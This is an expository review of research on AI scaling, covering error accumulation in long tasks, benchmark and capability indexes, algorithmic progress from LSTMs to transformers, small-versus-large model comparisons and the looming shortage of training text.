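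### Sinha's running-total experiment

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge, to test how models cope with length alone. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The researchers ran 100 samples on each of seven open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 families, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

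All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, the largest Qwen3, was more likely than not to have made a mistake by turn 15. With a constant 99% accuracy per step, it would not have reached that point until turn 69. Larger models lasted for significantly more turns, and the benefit of size did not seem to shrink. Sinha's group sensibly did not fit a scaling law, because they had at most four sizes per family.

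Accuracy fell over successive turns. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns so that a chosen share of the answers were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more errors the model made next. They call this self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from pretraining, because a model that has learned to continue text plausibly will continue a record full of mistakes with another mistake. When the record contained no errors, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start. Models with over 200 billion parameters lost almost no accuracy in that case, but they still made more errors when the record contained errors.

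Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering, as RL had trained them to, showed no self-conditioning even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning also let models take many more steps at once. When models received all the words in a single turn and had to reach 80% accuracy, none that answered directly got beyond six steps. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120.

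A change in training removed a weakness that increasing model size had not, as the hypothesis predicts. This is a small case, though, and the two methods did not use equal compute, since reasoning needs far more at inference. Deleting older turns from the prompt also reduced the problem, but that works only when the model needs just the latest total. The task is also artificial. Sinha's group read failed runs from three more realistic tests of AI agents and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but they had to classify these by hand.

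### Where the independence assumption fails

The formula ln(s)/ln(p) assumes that every step is equally risky, that one step's outcome doesn't affect the next, and that nobody can correct a mistake. Self-conditioning makes later steps depend on earlier ones, which makes the true horizon shorter than the formula predicts. Correcting mistakes makes it longer, as when a programming agent runs its code, sees an error message and fixes the fault.

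The first assumption can be checked against METR's data. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that the task would take a person. The task length with a 50% success rate is then like the half-life of a radioactive atom, and the length with an 80% success rate should be about a third of it. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% length was only a quarter to a sixth of the 50% length, so agents were less dependable on moderately long tasks than a constant risk implies.

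*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) takes up the later work on this question. Gus Hamilton fitted a curve in which the risk can change as a task goes on:

success = e^(−(t/s)^κ)

Here t is the task's length, s sets the scale, and κ is 1 if the risk is constant and below 1 if it declines. Hamilton found values of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Values from 0.63 to 0.82 would reproduce the gap between METR's two horizons. Ord then dropped the constant-risk hypothesis and concluded that an agent's risk declines as it works.

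That conclusion may also be wrong, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent faces a high, constant risk on half of all tasks and a low, constant risk on the other half. Nearly all the long tasks it completes will come from the easier half, so the average risk appears to fall as tasks get longer, even though it is constant within each task. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these explanations, but success rates across different tasks cannot. METR's curves are therefore compatible with Sinha's finding that errors become more frequent within a run.

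### When scores do not follow loss

Lower loss does not always bring a higher score on a task. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which an earlier group had tested models of many sizes. On 18 of them (39%), the score followed a straight line when plotted against a simple transformation of the loss. On the other 28, the score got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped suddenly, showed no trend or was too noisy to interpret.

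The 39% is the share of tasks on which performance could be predicted by extrapolating from small models. Models improved on some of the other tasks too. For example, a task on which scores stay flat and then climb an S-curve counts as irregular here, because nobody could have predicted the climb from small models.

The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, using a test of conversational question answering. When loss was measured on C4 text, the RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss, but the C4 models did better when it was measured on computer code. Of ten tasks that appeared in two separate studies, three showed visibly different trends. On one of these, a test of common sense, scores rose cleanly in one study but changed direction in the other, which offered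 fewer answer choices.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, attribute most of this disorder to how people run the tests. They varied only the format of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. When models had to choose an answer's letter, scale explained 28% of the variation in loss, and the best model scored 82.0%. When they had to assign a probability to the text of each answer, scale explained 68%, but the best score was only 57.7%. When the letter and text were used together, scale explained 61% and the best score was 81.3%. With this combined format, an S-curve relating loss to accuracy also fitted models from other developers that had not been used to fit the curve.

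Poor tuning causes some of the remaining irregularity. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found no visible scaling law in models of 4 to 34 million parameters when they tried only 4 combinations of training settings at each size, but an accurate one when they tried 256. They also rely on another group's finding that models with equal pretraining loss have equal abilities when trained on the same data, even if their sizes and architectures differ. They add that better metrics reduce but do not eliminate the irregularity of test scores.

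Loss is therefore a fairly good guide to ability while the data stays fixed. But frontier developers change their data between model generations, so whether loss falls or flattens across generations is weak evidence of whether ability is improving.

### Gaps that close and gaps that widen

An average can also improve smoothly while some of its parts lag behind. Held's group trained 255 models, 85 on each of three text collections, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations. They compared the loss on one kind of material with the loss on another:

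G(F) = γ·F^Δβ

G is the ratio of the two losses, F is training compute, γ is the initial disparity and Δβ is the difference between the two exponents. The gap closes if the weaker subject improves faster and widens if it improves more slowly.

On MMLU, scaling narrowed the gaps between subjects. Among models trained on openly licensed text, the humanities began 29% behind science and mathematics but were within 5% at the largest scale. Scaling also improved results on every variety of written English, but at different rates. Relative to American English, Canadian English gained 0.3% to 0.5% with each tenfold increase in compute, Singaporean English barely changed, and Nigerian English lost 0.3% to 0.8%. With the openly licensed text, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other and ended about 5% and 2% behind American English. Varieties from countries with more English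 speakers online tended to improve faster, which suggests that the supply of training text is the cause.

Loss on Nigerian English kept falling, so it did not hit a ceiling. But these results help explain how a model could improve on average while falling further behind on some ability that its data rarely exercises, as Sutskever's version of the ceiling claim requires. The experiments are far too small to show whether this happens in frontier models, which take over 100,000 times as much compute to train.

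### One scale from many tests

Because each benchmark is informative only along the steep part of its S-curve, no single one can track progress for long. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, join many of them together. Their method, which underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

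score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The benchmark's slope determines how much more capability a model needs to score higher. In an example from Epoch AI's *Methodology*, going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on the benchmark WeirdML and about 13 on the puzzle test ARC-AGI, though the two are equally difficult. A computer finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the scores. The original study used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that were tested on the benchmarks of both.

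This fit makes no assumption about compute. Ho's group introduced one separately, to estimate how fast training methods improve:

C = k·ln(F) + b

F is training compute, k is the capability gained from scale, and b is the quality of the recipe. Three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each, gave estimates for k of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. At the average of 0.168, ten times the compute adds 0.39 units of capability, about 70% of the measured gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, that would raise a score of 80% to about 85%.

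The form of the equation implies answers to most of the hypothesis before anyone looks at the data. Every further 0.39 units takes ten times as much compute as the last, so returns diminish. The line never flattens, so there is no ceiling. Since every recipe has the same k, a better recipe is better by the same factor at every scale, so the lines for two recipes can never cross. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that new methods could change k, and that they had too little data to check. Depending on which LLaMA generation supplies k, their central estimate of progress in methods ranges from a fourfold to a twentyfold reduction in compute each year. Once they include the statistical error in the other quantities, the range widens to between no reduction and a fiftyfold one.

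Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, objects that these distances come from the S-curve that Epoch chose. Other curves can fit the scores equally well but would space the models differently. The method also assumes that the curves for different benchmarks differ only in position and steepness, which Lewis doubts. Without that assumption, the scores establish only the order of the models.

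Lewis applies this to the faster growth in the ECI from 2024. Reasoning models arrived then, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics and coding, which suit these models and separate them more sharply. Part of the acceleration could therefore come from the tests. METR's time horizons have the same problem, because they depend on a similar curve and on how human working time grows with task difficulty. If they were taken as a literal measure of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from 293 minutes to 719, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined.

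Lewis's objection mostly doesn't affect how models rank, so a complete plateau would still be visible, since new models would stop ranking above old ones on tests hard enough to separate them. A gradual slowdown is much harder to establish, because that requires knowing how much better one model is than another.

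## How one method overtakes another as compute grows

Judging which of two methods is better is easier than measuring how capable a model is, because the comparison needs no scale of capability. Researchers choose a level of performance, such as a certain loss or test score, and work out how much training compute each method needs to reach it. The ratio between the two amounts is the compute-equivalent gain. If an old method reaches some loss with 3 × 10²⁰ operations and a new one reaches it with 10²⁰, the new method has a gain of three at that loss. Stretching the performance scale doesn't change this ratio, so Lewis's objection to capability indexes doesn't apply to it. The claim that one method overtakes another is a claim about how this gain changes as compute grows.

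### Constant, exponent and floor

In the usual scaling law, L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L0, a new method can improve on an old one by lowering the constant A, raising the exponent α or lowering the floor L0.

A method with a smaller constant gives the same compute-equivalent gain at every scale. With an exponent of 0.155, for example, cutting the excess loss by a tenth has about the same effect as doubling the compute. The method is better from the start, so there is no point at which scaling the old one stops being worthwhile.

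A larger exponent makes the excess loss fall faster as compute grows, so a method that starts out worse can overtake another and keep extending its lead. This fits the hypothesis that another method does better beyond a certain point. But a larger exponent also makes scale more valuable, because each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger share of the excess loss.

A method with a lower loss floor eventually does better, whatever the other two numbers are. Once its loss drops below the old method's floor, no amount of compute lets the old method match it, and the compute-equivalent gain is infinite. This is the only case in which the old method has a limit that the new one lacks. The text is equally unpredictable for both methods if they predict the same text, so a higher floor would have to come from some defect in the old method that increasing its size cannot fix.

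### The crossover point

If the floors are equal, the two losses are equal wherever the excess losses are:

A₁·C^(−α₁) = A₂·C^(−α₂)

Multiplying both sides by C^(α₂) and dividing by A₁ gives C^(α₂−α₁) = A₂/A₁. The curves therefore cross at

C* = (A₂/A₁)^(1/(α₂−α₁))

If method 2 has the larger exponent, it does better than method 1 only when compute exceeds C*. Scaling-law exponents are small and differ little, so the power 1/(α₂−α₁) is large, and even a modest disadvantage takes a great deal of compute to overcome.

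Suppose excess loss falls as a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.10 for the old method and 0.15 for the new one, and that at 10¹⁸ operations the new method's excess loss is 1.5 times the old one's. That ratio is proportional to compute to the power −0.05, so the two losses are equal once compute has grown by a factor of 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300.

| Training compute (FLOP) | New method's excess loss, relative to the old | Compute-equivalent gain of the new method |
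|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 1.50 | 0.017 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.19 | 0.17 |
| 3.3 × 10²¹ | 1.00 | 1 |
| 10²³ | 0.84 | 5.5 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.67 | 55 |

At 10¹⁸ operations, the old method can match the new one with 1/58 of the compute. A laboratory limited to runs of up to 10²¹ operations would find the old method better every time. Large companies face the same problem with larger runs. If the handicap of 1.5 appeared at 10²² operations, the curves would cross at 3.3 × 10²⁵, more than Ord's estimate for all of GPT-4's training.

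A careful laboratory would look at the trend as well as the ranking, since the new method's handicap falls from 50% to 19% as compute grows from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰. But a forecast from that trend is very sensitive to the exponents. If they differed by 0.04 instead of 0.05, compute would have to grow about 25,000-fold from 10¹⁸ for the new method to catch up, compared with only about 860-fold if they differed by 0.06.

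Many innovations look good at small scale but not at large scale, according to Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5 and is quoted in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026). Filtering the training text may be one of them. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites a study in which filtering helped when compute was scarce, but with enough compute it was best not to filter. Which method does better can also depend on the supply of text, as it does in comparisons between ordinary language models and diffusion models, which refine a whole passage instead of writing it token by token.

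### From LSTMs to transformers

The switch from LSTMs to transformers is the change of method that researchers have studied most closely in this way. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on the earlier ones. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025, since revised), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

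They began with ablations, swapping single components of a 3.6-million-parameter transformer for alternatives and measuring how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. The largest gain, 87%, came from rescaling the signals inside the network before each layer's computation instead of after it. A better optimiser, the rule that adjusts the parameters, gave a gain of 67%. A newer way of encoding each token's position gave 44% and a newer activation function 17%, while the choice of learning-rate schedule made less than 5% difference.

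Together, these changes gave a smaller gain than the product of their separate gains. Four of them should have given a 3.55-fold gain but gave only a 1.33-fold one. For the whole step from the LSTM to a modern transformer, the product of the separate gains was 21.7 and the measured gain was 7.9. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine might run worse there than it did in the Model T because the other parts no longer suit it, so swapping parts one at a time exaggerates what each contributes. The size of the shortfall also depends on how it is measured. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves raises the gain from the four changes from 1.33 to 2.7.

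None of these results comes close to 22,000, so Gundlach's group tested whether the gain grows with scale. They trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. They subtracted a floor of 1.9 from every loss to get the excess loss, then fitted power laws to the best results. The exponent was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach an excess loss of 3.4, and 29 times as much to reach 2.5. With these exponents, halving the excess loss takes about 31,000 times the compute for an LSTM and about 1,700 times for a transformer.

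Most other changes had little effect on the exponent. A transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, and changing the optimiser also left the exponent nearly the same. These improvements therefore mainly lower the constant.

The transformer won because of its scaling exponent, but it did not clearly start behind. The two fitted laws cross near 10¹³ operations, about a thousandth of the smallest amount used in the fits, so the transformer was ahead throughout the fitted range. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility of methods that do worse at small scale and better at large scale, but their main example shows only a method that was already ahead extending its lead.

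The LSTM's curve also showed no sign of a plateau. A warning in 2016 that scaling LSTMs would reach a limit would have been right only in the sense that another method would do far better with the same compute. That method then increased the returns to scale, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

### The gains at 2023's scale

Gundlach's group extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. At that scale, an LSTM would need 352 times the compute of a transformer that follows Kaplan's advice on how to divide compute between model size and training text. Following Hoffmann's advice instead reduces the compute needed by a further factor of 3.7, and the remaining innovations together reduce it by a factor of 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. The two changes whose benefit depends on scale, from LSTM to transformer and from Kaplan's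 advice to Hoffmann's, account for 88% of that total, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors multiply.

The gain from switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's required no new architecture. Gundlach and colleagues estimated this gain by assuming Hoffmann's formula is correct and calculating the loss under each rule. The two rules do about equally well near 10¹⁹ operations, but the gap widens with more compute. At 10²⁵ operations the gain is roughly 45, because Kaplan's rule then prescribes a model with 6.4 trillion parameters trained on only about 260 billion tokens of text. A developer who followed Kaplan's rule would have got steadily poorer returns and could have mistaken a bad division of compute for a limit of scaling. How much this mattered historically is unclear, because the rule used for many models is unknown.

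The total of 3,360 is much less certain than it looks. The extrapolation, which Epoch AI calls heroic, covers about five orders of magnitude. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when Gundlach's group raised or lowered the difference between the two exponents by a quarter, with the measured loss at 10¹⁶ held fixed. The exponents also depend on the data and on how the text is split into tokens. Hoffmann's experiments implied an exponent of about 0.154 for transformers, well above the 0.093 found here.

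Tuning may matter even more, since Porian's reconstruction of Kaplan's experiment showed that poor settings easily distort a slope. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Their LSTM had a single layer and, following common practice, passed its corrections back through only 32 tokens at a time, while the transformer worked with 128. Better settings for the larger LSTMs could have steepened their curve.

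The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gains in all of these variations, so that finding is more robust than the estimate of the total gain. However, the 88% is their share of only the gains that the paper reconstructs. Ho's estimate of the total is 6.5 times larger, and if that entire difference came from improvements that work equally well at every scale, the share would fall to about 72%.

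It could also be higher. Gundlach's group assumed a constant gain of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Forethought cites two studies that estimate gains of 7 at 10²² operations and 20 at 10²⁰, both growing with compute. The two estimates are inconsistent, since the larger gain is at the smaller scale, but both studies suggest that this gain also depends on scale.

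### Did developers find what they were looking for?

The methods of the past decade may have suited large scale because developers were scaling up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, make this suggestion while asking whether AI could speed up its own development. They describe an extreme case with the formula

capability = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but any further rise in A achieves nothing until T grows too. In such a world, a halt in compute would eventually halt progress, however good the researchers were.

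Cunningham and colleagues argue that the field does not already have a stock of excellent methods ready for larger computers because nobody has a reason to look for methods they lack the compute to run, or any means of testing them. By the same reasoning, if compute stopped growing, researchers would have a strong reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then be a poor guide to what is possible with fixed compute.

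This reply is plausible, and a figure that Cunningham's group gives in passing supports it. They say algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year, which is rapid for a model that is tiny by current standards. They still call Gundlach's evidence of a bias towards large scale conclusive, which is generous given that the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters.

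In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) assume that investment in compute also leads to better algorithms. They conclude that growth in METR's time horizons must be proportional to growth in compute, so if compute growth slowed, time horizon growth would slow too. Their model rules out from the start the possibility that software could keep accelerating without more compute, so it cannot count as evidence against Cunningham's reply.

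Forethought adds that scale makes good methods easier to recognise. If nobody had discovered the transformer until 2026, even a badly built one would have beaten an LSTM by so much that researchers could hardly have missed it. In 2017, with far less compute, the advantage was smaller and easier to mistake for the effect of better tuning.

### How fast methods improve

A new method can also overtake an old one through many small improvements, without any leap. Estimates of how fast these improvements add up differ widely. In the table, a factor of 3 means the compute needed for a given performance falls to a third each year.

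| Estimate | Yearly factor | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 (1.5 to 64) | Pretraining of published models |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3 (2 to 40) | Published models, mostly pretraining |
| Epoch AI's best guess | 10 (2 to 50) | All training stages |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | Extrapolated from small experiments |

The estimates based on published models all infer progress from models that differ in compute, date and developer at once, which is a weakness. Ho's method also assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that correcting this could make the estimated rate of progress up to nine times slower. The test results may also be misleading if developers prepare their models for the tests.

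Epoch AI's best guess is that efficiency improves tenfold a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model's recipe would be about a million times more efficient. Epoch AI finds this hard to explain because the two architectures don't look different enough. Some of the gain could come from methods that help more as compute grows, as Gundlach's group found, and some from better training data.

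Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that data explains most of what is called algorithmic progress, and that using the term for everything other than compute is misleading. Patel and Han (2026) tested this in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They combined model recipes from GPT-2 in 2019 to OLMo-2 in 2025 with public text collections from the same years, trained the combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At the largest scale, the newest data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0, and the newest model recipe gave 3.7.

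When Patel and Han changed both at once, the gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. This is far below the 44-fold gain expected from multiplying the two separate gains. Gundlach's ablations had shown a similar shortfall. Forecasts that multiply separate sources of progress are therefore likely to be too high.

Patel and Han think work on models mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable, by preventing failures such as unstable training or a lack of memory. This benefit barely shows up in a test at 10¹⁹ operations. They also suspect that careful selection of text matters less for large models, which can learn from almost anything. If so, the relative importance of data and models could be quite different at the frontier.

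If the gains from new methods depend on scale, there is no single rate of progress in methods. Gundlach's group illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary transformer, assuming a constant twofold gain over the latter. The apparent progress comes from running the same method at larger scale, since nothing new is invented after the first model.

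Using an earlier version of Gundlach's figures, Forethought found that between 2017 and 2025 the gain over an LSTM grew to about 21,400-fold for developers who kept increasing their compute. With compute held at 10¹⁸ operations, the gain reached only 155-fold, nearly all of it from the switch to the transformer.

### Small models that beat large ones

Sara Hooker offers what looks like direct evidence that scale has lost its advantage. She led research at the AI company Cohere and now runs Adaption Labs, which is developing models that keep learning after release. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing quickly, and that small models now routinely beat much larger ones.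 Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Cohere's Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B (the numbers are billions of parameters). *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hooker found the same trend across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard of open models.

Parameter count is a poor measure of scale, however, because training compute depends equally on the amount of text. The next table gives each model's estimated training compute, calculated as six operations per parameter per token from the developers' published token counts.

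| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM 176B | 2022 | 176 billion | 0.37 trillion | 3.9 × 10²³ |
| Falcon 180B | 2023 | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Llama-3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama-3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Falcon has over 22 times as many parameters as Llama-3 8B but took only about five times the compute to train. BLOOM, though also much larger, took less compute than Llama-3 8B. Much of the apparent advantage of small models over large ones therefore comes from a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data. Llama-3 8B was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, far above the roughly 20 that minimise training compute, because a smaller model takes less compute to run afterwards.

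The better division of compute doesn't explain the remaining factor of five for Falcon. If both models had used the same recipe, Hoffmann's formula would give Falcon an excess loss of about 0.19 and Llama-3 8B about 0.26. Llama's figure extrapolates well beyond the data used to fit the formula, however, because the model was trained on so much text per parameter. Something else in Meta's recipe must have been better, most likely the data. Part of the difference may also come from the developers, since another developer might have trained a better model than Falcon with the same compute in 2023.

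These results would show a limit to scale only if the improvements helped small models and not large ones. The Llama-3 family is a fair test because Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions on the same amount of text. Meta reported that the larger model scored 79.5% on MMLU, a test of academic subjects, and the smaller one scored 66.6%. Both were trained with the improved methods, and the larger model still benefited from its extra compute. Hooker's comparisons of old large models with new small ones measure progress in methods. That progress reduces the compute needed for a given result, but it does not show that further scale is useless.

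Some small models also perform well because developers trained them to imitate larger ones, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the larger model's performance with 3% of the training compute. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce an existing level of ability, but someone must train the larger model first.

In the Indian Express interview *Making models bigger won't get us far, AI must adapt like humans* (2026), Hooker defends a narrower position than the essay's title suggests. She says that "just making the model bigger is done" and that she does not expect anyone to quadruple the size of their model in the next year, even if pretraining still brings some gains. But she considers RL and longer computation at the time of use promising, with much larger gains for the compute they need. Her claim is about where to use compute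 next, and her company, which is building on those techniques, would benefit if she is right.

Her evidence bears more directly on a large model's value than on its ability. Epoch AI's best guess is that methods improve tenfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with ten times a rival's compute would lose that advantage in about a year if only the rival's methods improved. The developer with more compute can keep the lead by applying the same improvements, but has to pay for another large training run.

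## What happens when training text runs short

A larger training run needs more text as well as more chips, and the supply of text grows far more slowly. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while the public web probably grows by less than a tenth a year. People who say that scaling will run into a shortage therefore most often mean a shortage of text. This is also the easiest shortage to study, because researchers can create one in a small experiment and see which method works best.

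### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues published the standard estimate of the stock of web text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and revised it in 2024. The revised version starts from the size of Google's index, about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token is about four bytes. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, Villalobos and colleagues estimate the stock at 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

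Much of this text is too poor to train on. Based on filtering experiments, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data* assumes that developers can use between 10% and 40% of it, which leaves roughly 50 to 200 trillion tokens. The paper then multiplies this total by up to five, because a model can usefully train on the same text more than once. This gives the commonly quoted "effective stock" of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. Since this figure already includes repetition, increasing it to account for repeated text would count the same gain twice.

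Villalobos and colleagues expect the largest training sets to reach the size of the effective stock between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. In the original version of their paper, they expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. Their estimate changed partly because well-filtered web pages proved better for training than hand-picked collections, which means much more of the web now counts as good text. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025, keeps much the same range for the stock and says frontier training runs could use all of it before 2030.

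The earlier formula for training compute C, combined with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, gives the amount of text that a run needs:

tokens = √(20·C/6)

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters, at 20 tokens each | Tokens, at 20 per parameter | Tokens, at 100 per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 0.9 trillion | 18 trillion | 41 trillion |
| 10²⁷ | 2.9 trillion | 58 trillion | 129 trillion |
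| 10²⁸ | 9.1 trillion | 183 trillion | 408 trillion |
| 10²⁹ | 29 trillion | 577 trillion | 1,291 trillion |

The last column is for developers who train smaller models on more text to save on inference. The text needed grows with the square root of compute, so a fivefold increase in compute requires only 2.2 times as much text. Even so, a run of 10²⁷ operations needs about as much text as the low estimate of the usable supply, and a run of 10²⁸ needs nearly as much as the high estimate. The largest run that Epoch AI lists, for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. If compute for the largest runs grows fivefold a year, a run of 10²⁸ would take place in the first half of 2027.

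These requirements are uncertain too. With its published coefficients, Hoffmann's formula gives about 630 trillion tokens at 10²⁸ operations instead of 183 trillion, because its two exponents are not quite equal.

Finding more human text would help only a little. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but that using all of this text would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half. Using it would also seriously violate users' privacy, and rival companies each hold only part of it. Paying people to write more is impractical at this scale. Ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

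Images and video are a more promising source, though Epoch AI's publications differ on how promising. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that the two together amount to about 1,650 trillion token-equivalents and judged that too little to prevent a bottleneck. *AI in 2030* suggests that such material could multiply the public stock by ten or more, provided that training on it improves valuable abilities as much as training on text does, which nobody has shown.

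### What repeating text is worth

The simplest response to a shortage is to train on the same text again. In 2023 Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues measured what this achieves, by training models of up to 8.7 billion parameters on web text that they repeated a varying number of times. They assumed that each pass is worth a fixed percentage less than the one before. Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, give the resulting formula:

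D′ = U + U·R·(1 − e^(−(k−1)/R))

Muennighoff's group found that each pass over the same text adds about 6% less than the previous one. Training on a text four times is therefore as useful as training once on 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 40 passes are as useful as 14.9 times as much. However many passes are made, the equivalent never exceeds 16 times the original amount.

Suppose that 100 trillion tokens of good text exist. A training run of 10²⁸ operations would go through them 1.8 times, with almost no loss from the repetition. A run of 10²⁹ would go through them 5.8 times, equivalent to 5.1 times as much fresh text, which is still a small loss. A run of 10³⁰ would need 18 passes, equivalent to only 11 times as much fresh text. The ordinary recipe can therefore scale roughly a hundred times beyond 10²⁷ operations before the shortage does much harm.

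After that it approaches a limit. However often a model reads the 100 trillion tokens, they never help more than 1,600 trillion fresh ones would. With that much text, Hoffmann's formula gives an excess loss of about 0.023 even for a model of unlimited size. By the law used earlier, a training run of about 10³⁰ operations with no shortage of text would reach about the same loss.

Muennighoff's law may be too kind to large models, because in it extra parameters can become useless but never harmful. In practice a large model trained on too little text can overfit, which means that it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, add a term for this. With the irreducible loss written as L0 again, their law is

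L = L0 + (Lmax − L0)·h/(1 + h)

h = a/N^α + b/D^β + c·N^γ/U^δ

Lmax is the loss of a model that has learned nothing and guesses evenly among all possible tokens. N is the number of parameters, and D is the total number of tokens the model reads, counting repeats. The three terms of h stand for a model that is too small, training that is too short, and overfitting. When h is zero, the loss is at its floor, and as h grows, the loss approaches Lmax.

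Fitted to Muennighoff's 2023 experiments, with L0 at 2.114 and Lmax at 10.825, the second line becomes

h = 0.090/n^0.391 + 0.011/d^0.929 + 0.032·n^0.793/u^0.852

where n counts parameters in units of 450 million, d counts total tokens in units of 17.4 billion, and u counts unique tokens in units of 795 million.

The overfitting term rises with model size, so any fixed amount of text has a best model size. With 795 million unique tokens and unlimited training, the formula gives a loss of 3.60 for a model of 59 million parameters, 3.05 for one of 590 million, and 4.02 for one of 5.9 billion. Making the model ten times larger than the best size raises the loss more than making it ten times smaller. Ten times as much unique text would raise the best size to 3.1 billion parameters and lower the loss to 2.63.

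This is one of the most direct statements of a scaling limit in the field, but the evidence for it is mixed. Bryant and Liu held back the Muennighoff runs that used the most compute and predicted their results from the rest. Their law was typically off by about 6%, and Muennighoff's by about 9%. Bryant and Liu's law did best in 16 of 18 such tests across nine sets of experiments. But one of the two exceptions was their own experiment, which trained small language models repeatedly on children's stories. There, Muennighoff's law had less than half the error on the runs that used the most compute.

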